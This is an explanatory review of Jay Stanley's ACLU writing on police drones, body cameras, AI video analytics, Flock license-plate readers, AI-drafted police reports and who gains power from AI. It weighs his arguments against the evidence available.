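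Nobody in the drone videos looked up. Stanley thought this answered the old question about helicopters, because people on the ground didn't know the drones were there. The cameras also recorded the insides of apartments through their windows, including furniture and a Persian carpet. To protect privacy, some departments point the camera forward while the drone flies to a call, but he thought this footage refuted the argument for this practice. In one flight, logged as a suspicious person in a vehicle, the drone followed two men as they drove around the city. Stanley began to find them suspicious himself, but then they parked, took a basketball out of the trunk and went to play.

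Many flights seemed to achieve nothing, but forty-eight hours is a small sample. Stanley acknowledged that some of the flights were for training and that a flight that finds nothing can save officers a trip. He concluded that criminologists or other independent observers should follow the flights from the original call onward and publish how many were useful. He and Crump had asked for essentially the same audit in 2011, and the videos support an audit better than they support any particular limit on flights.

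### Who else gets to fly

In 2011, Stanley and Crump asked whether the government would cite terrorism to keep drones for itself. By 2026, Stanley thought something similar was happening. In *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, he pointed to a ban on new foreign-made drones, which would price out ordinary buyers, and a federal order that treated flights over moving immigration enforcement vehicles as violations of national defence airspace. In September the ACLU filed a brief supporting a Minnesota photojournalist's lawsuit over such restrictions (ACLU, *Levine v. FAA*).

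The FAA also proposed letting the operators of chemical plants, private prisons and similar facilities apply for a ban on drones overhead. In *Flight Restrictions Threaten to Smother Drone Journalism* (2026), Stanley accepted that this made sense for a nuclear power plant. But he pointed out that companies with something to hide would have the most reason to apply. An amateur's drone had revealed a river of pig's blood flowing from a Texas slaughterhouse, which led to criminal charges. The proposal had exceptions for drone companies but didn't mention journalists. Stanley wanted the FAA to take journalism into account and to define more tightly the "debilitating" harm that would justify a ban.

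His position has some tension, because he also wants towns to have wide authority to ban drones, and a town could use that authority against a reporter as easily as against Amazon. He answers that local rules must respect the First Amendment and not single out newsgathering for worse treatment. That would stop a ban aimed at reporters, but perhaps not a general ban that also covered them.

### Body cameras

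Stanley's October 2013 white paper supported police body cameras on condition that departments had the right policies. The public benefits from some recordings, such as video of a police shooting, which may be the best evidence of what happened. But officers also wear the cameras into homes and record people in the middle of a family fight or a breakdown.

The ACLU later turned its recommendations into a model law. Stanley summarised the approach in the 2023 drone paper because he wanted police to treat drone video the same way. Police should delete sensitive footage promptly and restrict who can see it. If a video shows a police shooting, the public's interest in seeing it comes first, and a department shouldn't be able to withhold it by citing an ongoing investigation. He wrote that some jurisdictions had adopted this approach.

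Stanley was prepared to oppose body cameras when the policies for their use were bad. The ACLU lists a September 2015 post in which he urged the Justice Department not to fund body cameras for the Los Angeles police. He updated his recommendations in January 2017.

That October, researchers in the Washington, D.C. government published a large test of whether the cameras changed police behavior. They had randomly assigned 2,224 officers to wear a camera or not, and found no statistically significant difference in use of force or civilian complaints. Stanley responded in November with a post titled "Should We Reassess Police Body Cameras Based on Latest Study?"

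More recently, in *ICE Agents to Wear Body Cameras But the Fix is In* (2026), he wrote that the failure of many states and cities to require the release of important footage was "a big reason" why cameras had done little to reduce police shootings and abuses. That is plausible, but the Washington study can't confirm it. The study compared officers with and without cameras in a single department, so it couldn't show whether better rules would have changed the results.

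The 2026 post was about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In August, the agency said it expected every field officer to have a camera by the end of the month, according to the Associated Press' *ICE says it expects to equip every field officer with body cameras* (2026). ICE's policy gives the agency the final say over what the public sees, and it will release footage of deaths in custody and serious injuries only if that is "in the best interests of the agency". Stanley noted that police departments usually at least claim to be acting in the public interest when they withhold video. More than six months after the shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, the Department of Homeland Security had not released footage from the four officers there who wore cameras.

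Stanley acknowledged that federal agents' cameras had saved some people from charges based on agents' lies. But he thought the cameras could be "worse than nothing" without good rules, because an agency could publish the videos that flattered it and withhold the rest. He also no longer thought good rules would be enough for ICE. He called the cameras a "band-aid" and wanted Congress to restructure the immigration agencies and repeal their legal immunities.

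## What has he argued about AI and surveillance?

Stanley has argued for more than a decade that software will remove the main practical limit on camera surveillance, which is the cost of paying people to watch. Much of the technology he warned about is now on sale. More broadly, he worries about the power AI could give governments and companies over everyone else.

### Watched by a computer

In July 2012, Stanley wrote two posts on what counts as an invasion of privacy when a computer rather than a person is watching. He and Steinhardt had already argued in 2007 that people fear surveillance for its consequences, which a computer can also cause. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*, Stanley (2019) restated the argument and cited the second of the 2012 posts. On this view, people talk freely among strangers in a city, or to a priest or doctor who has to keep their secrets, because they don't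 expect to suffer for it later.

Defining an invasion of privacy by its consequences is a little narrow. Most people would object to a stranger secretly watching them undress, even if nothing came of it. But the definition explains how surveillance can be harmful even when no human is looking. It also suggests asking who receives an automated surveillance system's alerts and what they can do in response.

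In August 2012 he wrote a post about video analytics, software that interprets what a camera records instead of only storing it. The ACLU lists the post as "Video Analytics: A Brain Behind the Eye?", a metaphor he used again in the 2019 report.

### *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance*

The report, published in June 2019, begins by explaining that cameras and storage had become cheap but watching the footage was still expensive, so nobody looked at most of it. Stanley also cited Justice Department experts who found that after 20 minutes of watching screens, most people's attention falls well below an acceptable level.

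Stanley cited an industry estimate from 2014 that implies about 40 million surveillance cameras in the United States. By a rough calculation that is not from the report, watching them all at once would take 4 million guards if each guard watched ten screens. With three shifts, that makes 12 million guards a day, or about one US resident in 27.

No government or company will hire that many people, but software can do the same work cheaply. Stanley expected analysing video to become as cheap as collecting it. The result would be a society in which "agents of authority" constantly evaluate how everyone behaves in public.

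Finally, Stanley argued that people who know this will change how they behave, and compared it to driving with a police car behind you. He was especially worried about systems that learn what is normal in a place from hours of footage and flag anything that differs. People would soon work out that unusual behaviour attracts attention and start to avoid it.

This step is the least certain part of the argument, and Stanley supported it mainly with everyday examples. A chilling effect depends on people knowing that software is judging them. He acknowledged that Americans had become used to ordinary cameras, and they may get used to smarter ones. He later watched leaked videos from San Francisco police drones, in which nobody looked up at the drones.

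For the report, the ACLU reviewed scores of papers by computer vision researchers, and Stanley also drew on what companies were advertising. He grouped what he found into seven areas:

- **Recognising actions.** Companies already sold alarms for loitering, abandoned bags and people lying on the floor. Honeywell offered one alarm for when a person starts running and another for when they stop.
- **Detecting anomalies**, including unusual movements in a crowd.
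- **Understanding context**, such as clothes, tattoos, the words on a T-shirt, or who seems to be friends with whom.
- **Recognising emotions** from faces, voices, posture or even heart rate.
- **Tracking everyone across a wide area**, either from the air or by linking cameras on the ground.
- **Searching stored video.** One product, BriefCam, could show everyone who had passed a camera over many hours within a few minutes, and filter them to show only women or only cyclists.
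- **Better cameras**, including some that turn and zoom in on a person without an operator.

He warned that there was a lot of hype and that many of these products would not work reliably, but this didn't reassure him. If the software worked, it would give whoever ran it detailed knowledge of people's lives, and if it didn't, guards and police would act on its mistakes. Because this argument holds even if the software improves, it is stronger than the one he and Steinhardt made after the Tampa trial, which relied heavily on the software's failure.

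The report lists seven dangers, and the first is the chilling effect. The others are:

- **New kinds of data.** Whatever a computer can recognise, it can also record, including what people carry and whom they meet.
- **Bogus or untested analytics.** Even a 1 or 2 percent error rate can be unworkable when a system monitors thousands of people.
- **Discrimination.** Software that has learned what is normal in a very white suburb might raise an alarm when a Black man walks through it, though nobody programmed it to.
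- **Over-enforcement.** Cameras could catch every driver who overstays a parking meter by 30 seconds.
- **Abuse.** In the 1990s, a Washington, D.C. police officer recorded the license plates of cars outside gay bars so that he could extort money from married men.
- **Violations of the Constitution.** The ACLU believed, for example, that the government would breach the Fourth Amendment if it measured people's heart rates without suspecting them of anything.

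His best evidence on bogus analytics came from five scientists who reviewed more than a thousand papers and found no support for the common assumption that facial movements readily reveal how someone feels. Stanley went further, writing that mind-reading by video camera "is never going to be possible". The review doesn't show that, because it covered only faces and the evidence so far. But it does support his practical point that an officer shouldn't trust a camera that labels someone as angry.

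In *Video Surveillance by Computer*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2019) called the report "fantastic" and told his readers to read all of it. One reader commented that he saw no sign of enormous progress, because the staff at his local train station still looked at their phones while pretending to watch the screens.

### What he wanted the law to do

Stanley made 15 recommendations for government. Three of them would restrict the technology the most:

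- No agency should use video analytics until its legislature has approved it, after consulting the public.
- Nobody should use it for "general public suspicion generation" or to collect identifiable data on a mass scale.
- A system should not make decisions on its own that have legal implications or could significantly affect people's lives, unless those people have freely consented.

The consent rule would amount to a ban on such decisions in public places, because someone walking down a street has no obvious way to give meaningful consent to every camera.

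He wanted companies to follow the same rules, but conceded that the law can't impose all of them. The First Amendment generally protects the right to record whatever is in plain view in public, a right Stanley has spent years defending for people who film the police. He thought the Constitution would still allow some limits, such as a law to stop large companies from installing AI cameras on a mass scale. He based this partly on a 2012 case in which most of the Supreme Court's justices agreed that tracking a car for 28 days had violated the driver's reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. But the police did the tracking in that case, so it doesn't settle how far a legislature may restrict a private company that has free speech rights of its own.

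### Large AI models and today's cameras

Stanley wrote in a post on large AI models that by March 2025 most commercial surveillance cameras had some form of video analytics built in. He had been right that the technology would spread, but cameras that have it don't necessarily use it to judge everyone who walks past. He also reported that the older software often performed poorly.

He thought vision language models, which combine image recognition with the general knowledge of a chatbot, would change this. Developers had to train the older software on huge numbers of pictures of each thing it had to recognise. A newer model might pick out a zebra without having seen one, because it has learned from text that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes. Users can also give it instructions in ordinary language, and one of Stanley's examples was "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood".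 In 2019 he had worried mostly about software that discriminates without anyone intending it, but an operator could use an instruction like this to discriminate deliberately.

He put the cost of analysing video with one of these models at roughly 10 cents an hour, or $876 a year to watch one camera around the clock. Watching all 40 million would cost about $35 billion a year. That was still too expensive for most cameras, so his 2019 prediction about costs had not fully come true. But a guard who earned $20 an hour and watched ten screens would cost 20 times as much per camera. Analysing still images taken at intervals would be cheaper than analysing continuous video. Stanley cited the technologist Simon Willison, who calculated that a Google model could describe his 68,000 photos for $1.68. At the same price per image, checking one frame every ten seconds would cost about 21 cents a day.

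Stanley also warned that the new models were unreliable. When the research firm IPVM tested one security company's product in early 2025, some results were "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". AI models have improved a great deal since then, so those results are a poor guide to their accuracy now.

Later that year he wrote about cases that fit both of his 2019 fears. The ACLU's list of his posts includes one from July 2025 reporting that Flock Safety was using AI to alert police to drivers whose movements it flagged as suspicious. This is very close to the "suspicion generation" he had wanted to prohibit. The list also includes an October post about armed police who handcuffed a young Black man because an AI system had mistaken his bag of Doritos for a gun.

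Face recognition lets cameras identify the people they film. Stanley warned in 2019 that it could turn every camera into a "digital checkpoint", and in December 2024 he wrote that it threatened to replace tickets and ID at sports events. His April 2026 post on New Orleans, where police were still using live face recognition despite a city law, describes much the same practice as the Tampa trial 25 years earlier. The New Orleans case also shows a weakness in his main recommendation, approval by a legislature, which protects people only if the police obey the legislature. A city therefore also needs a way to enforce its rules.

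### The campaign against Flock

Flock sells police departments access to a nationwide network of license plate readers. A single reader reveals little about anyone, but a network can show a driver's movements over weeks. Stanley and Steinhardt warned in 2003 about combining scattered records in this way.

Stanley's first paper on Flock, in March 2022, described its product as a "new AI-driven mass-surveillance system". In *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*, Stanley (2025) told communities that the system now did more than record which car was where and when. He also wrote that ICE was using Flock's data. His advice became more confrontational over time. In 2023 he explained how to "pump the brakes" on a police department's use of Flock. By June 2026, his author page listed the ACLU's *How to Fight Deployment of Flock* (2026), a guide to tactics for communities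 that want to stop or limit the company's license plate readers.

Stanley (2026) reported in *Flock CEO Goes Ballistic on Critics* that Flock's chief executive responded by accusing critics of trying to "normalize lawlessness" and "let murderers go free". Stanley called such attacks demagogic and attributed them to growing public pressure on the company. The accusations were unfair to people who object to tracking millions of innocent drivers, but some of those drivers might accept the tracking if it solved enough murders. Criticizing the chief executive's rudeness doesn't establish how many murders the tracking solves.

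The ACLU's *Flock Safety Credibility Lost as it Repeatedly Lies to City Councils*, which also appears on Stanley's author page, made harsher accusations in July. One concerned Oshkosh, Wisconsin, where Flock had made an inaccurate statement in a dispute over a feature that maps where a vehicle has been. Flock called the statement "one small misconception" and the dispute "a minor nuance". The ACLU argued that the statement was part of a pattern. The charge of lying depends on that pattern, because a single false statement could be a mistake. The ACLU advised officials to be extremely hesitant to believe anything the company told them.

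In August 2026, Flock announced new safeguards and said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams, "Abuse of Flock technology, at any level, is unacceptable." It would require officers to enter a case code for every search, and it promoted a tool for auditing searches. Stanley's colleague Chad Marlow replied that officers had easily got around an earlier requirement to give a reason. He pointed out that nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so the tool might be catching 95 percent of them or 5 percent. He wanted an independent evaluator to test the tool.

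Stanley had argued the previous October that audit logs are not an effective check on the police. That may be slightly too pessimistic. Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding* reports that in Cleveland, journalists found 160 immigration-related searches in a single month of Flock's logs. City officials had assured residents months earlier that protections were in place to prevent such searches. The logs did reveal the searches, but only after they had happened and someone outside the government had read the logs.

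The wider campaign against Flock has had results. Common Dreams cited a count by a project called Ban Flock Cameras of 82 contracts terminated between August 2021 and May 2026, nearly half of them in the first five months of 2026. In July, Flock also dropped a feature that used street microphones to listen for human distress, according to *Matthew Guariglia's Techdirt Profile*. Stanley had criticised similar "aggression detectors" in 2019, but the warning about Flock's version came from EFF.

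It is hard to say how much of this is due to Stanley. The Washington Examiner's *Flock safety called its critics 'terrorists.'* (2026) noted that EFF and the Institute for Justice have long criticised plate readers too. Local residents also did much of the work of persuading their councils. A cancelled contract may not end the surveillance, because a city can buy readers from another company. On 25 August, Stanley published a warning about Flock's competitors.

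### AI-drafted police reports

In 2019, Stanley noted that Axon, the dominant maker of police body cameras, planned to use AI only to redact video and eventually to help officers write reports. At the time he was more concerned that body cameras would start flagging people as suspicious, which would turn a tool for holding police accountable into one for watching the community.

In December 2024, Stanley published a white paper arguing that police departments shouldn't allow officers to draft reports with AI, along with a post about transparency and bias. This is a firmer position than his conditional support for body cameras. One reason to be strict is that a police report is evidence, useful partly because it records the officer's memory independently of the camera footage. If software writes the first draft from the footage, a court may end up with two versions of the same source.

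In May 2026 he wrote about studies that cast doubt on the value of AI-assisted reports, according to the ACLU. Like the case he and Steinhardt made about Tampa, this argument would weaken if the product improved.

In a post the ACLU published in August 2026, Stanley argued that the companies can have incentives to distort what the reports contain, an objection that applies however good the software is. Axon, for instance, also makes Tasers, so it has a commercial interest in how police reports describe them. This is a good reason to let outsiders test the software, though it doesn't show that any company has slanted a report.

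### "Who will AI empower?"

In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) gave his clearest account of what worries him about AI in general. He started from George Orwell's idea that some weapons, such as tanks, favour despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while others, such as muskets, are "inherently democratic". When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it seemed to Stanley to be the kind of technology that favours despots, but by 2025 he was more hopeful.

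Stanley cares most about whom AI will empower. He considers this question far more urgent than the race between the United States and China or "speculative musings about AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI). In his worst case, one or a few companies control the language models that everyone uses. They could filter what people learn, build in biases that are hard to detect, refuse service to people they dislike and spy on everyone else. He thinks this could happen even if the technology stopped improving. In a better future, many different models would be available, some small enough to run on a person's own computer, and reporters could use them to search masses of government records.

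Stanley accepts in the post that AI might improve rapidly, perhaps even to "human-like conscious intelligence", and says the distribution of power would then matter even more. He doesn't discuss whether AI could escape human control.

He extended the distinction using the political theorist Langdon Winner's comparison of nuclear and solar power. Nuclear power needs central control partly because it is dangerous, whereas people can safely put solar panels on their own roofs. Stanley hopes language models will turn out more like solar power. But if the most capable models were dangerous in themselves, Winner's reasoning would favour controlling them tightly over making them widely available.

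Much of his optimism rested on the cost of training. In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, Stanley (2025) noted that GPT-4 had reportedly cost more than $100 million to train. He argued that making base models bigger now brought developers much less in return, so the giants' money might matter less. He cautioned that this might be true only "for now", and that running finished models and the later stages of training were taking up more computing power.

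In *Open vs. Closed*, Stanley (2025) also argued that open models, which anyone can download and modify, are a check on concentrated power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that censored topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, the search company Perplexity made a version without the censorship. Nobody outside the developer can do that with a closed model. The best open models are still only months behind the leading closed ones.

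Open models make surveillance harder to control, however. A model that runs cheaply on anyone's computer gives more power to reporters, but also to store owners and police departments with a lot of cameras. Stanley recognised this in March 2025, when he welcomed the spread of AI beyond the big companies and said that it made legal limits vital. If he gets the open models he wants, regulating a few large suppliers will do less to control surveillance, and the rules will have to reach everyone who operates a camera.
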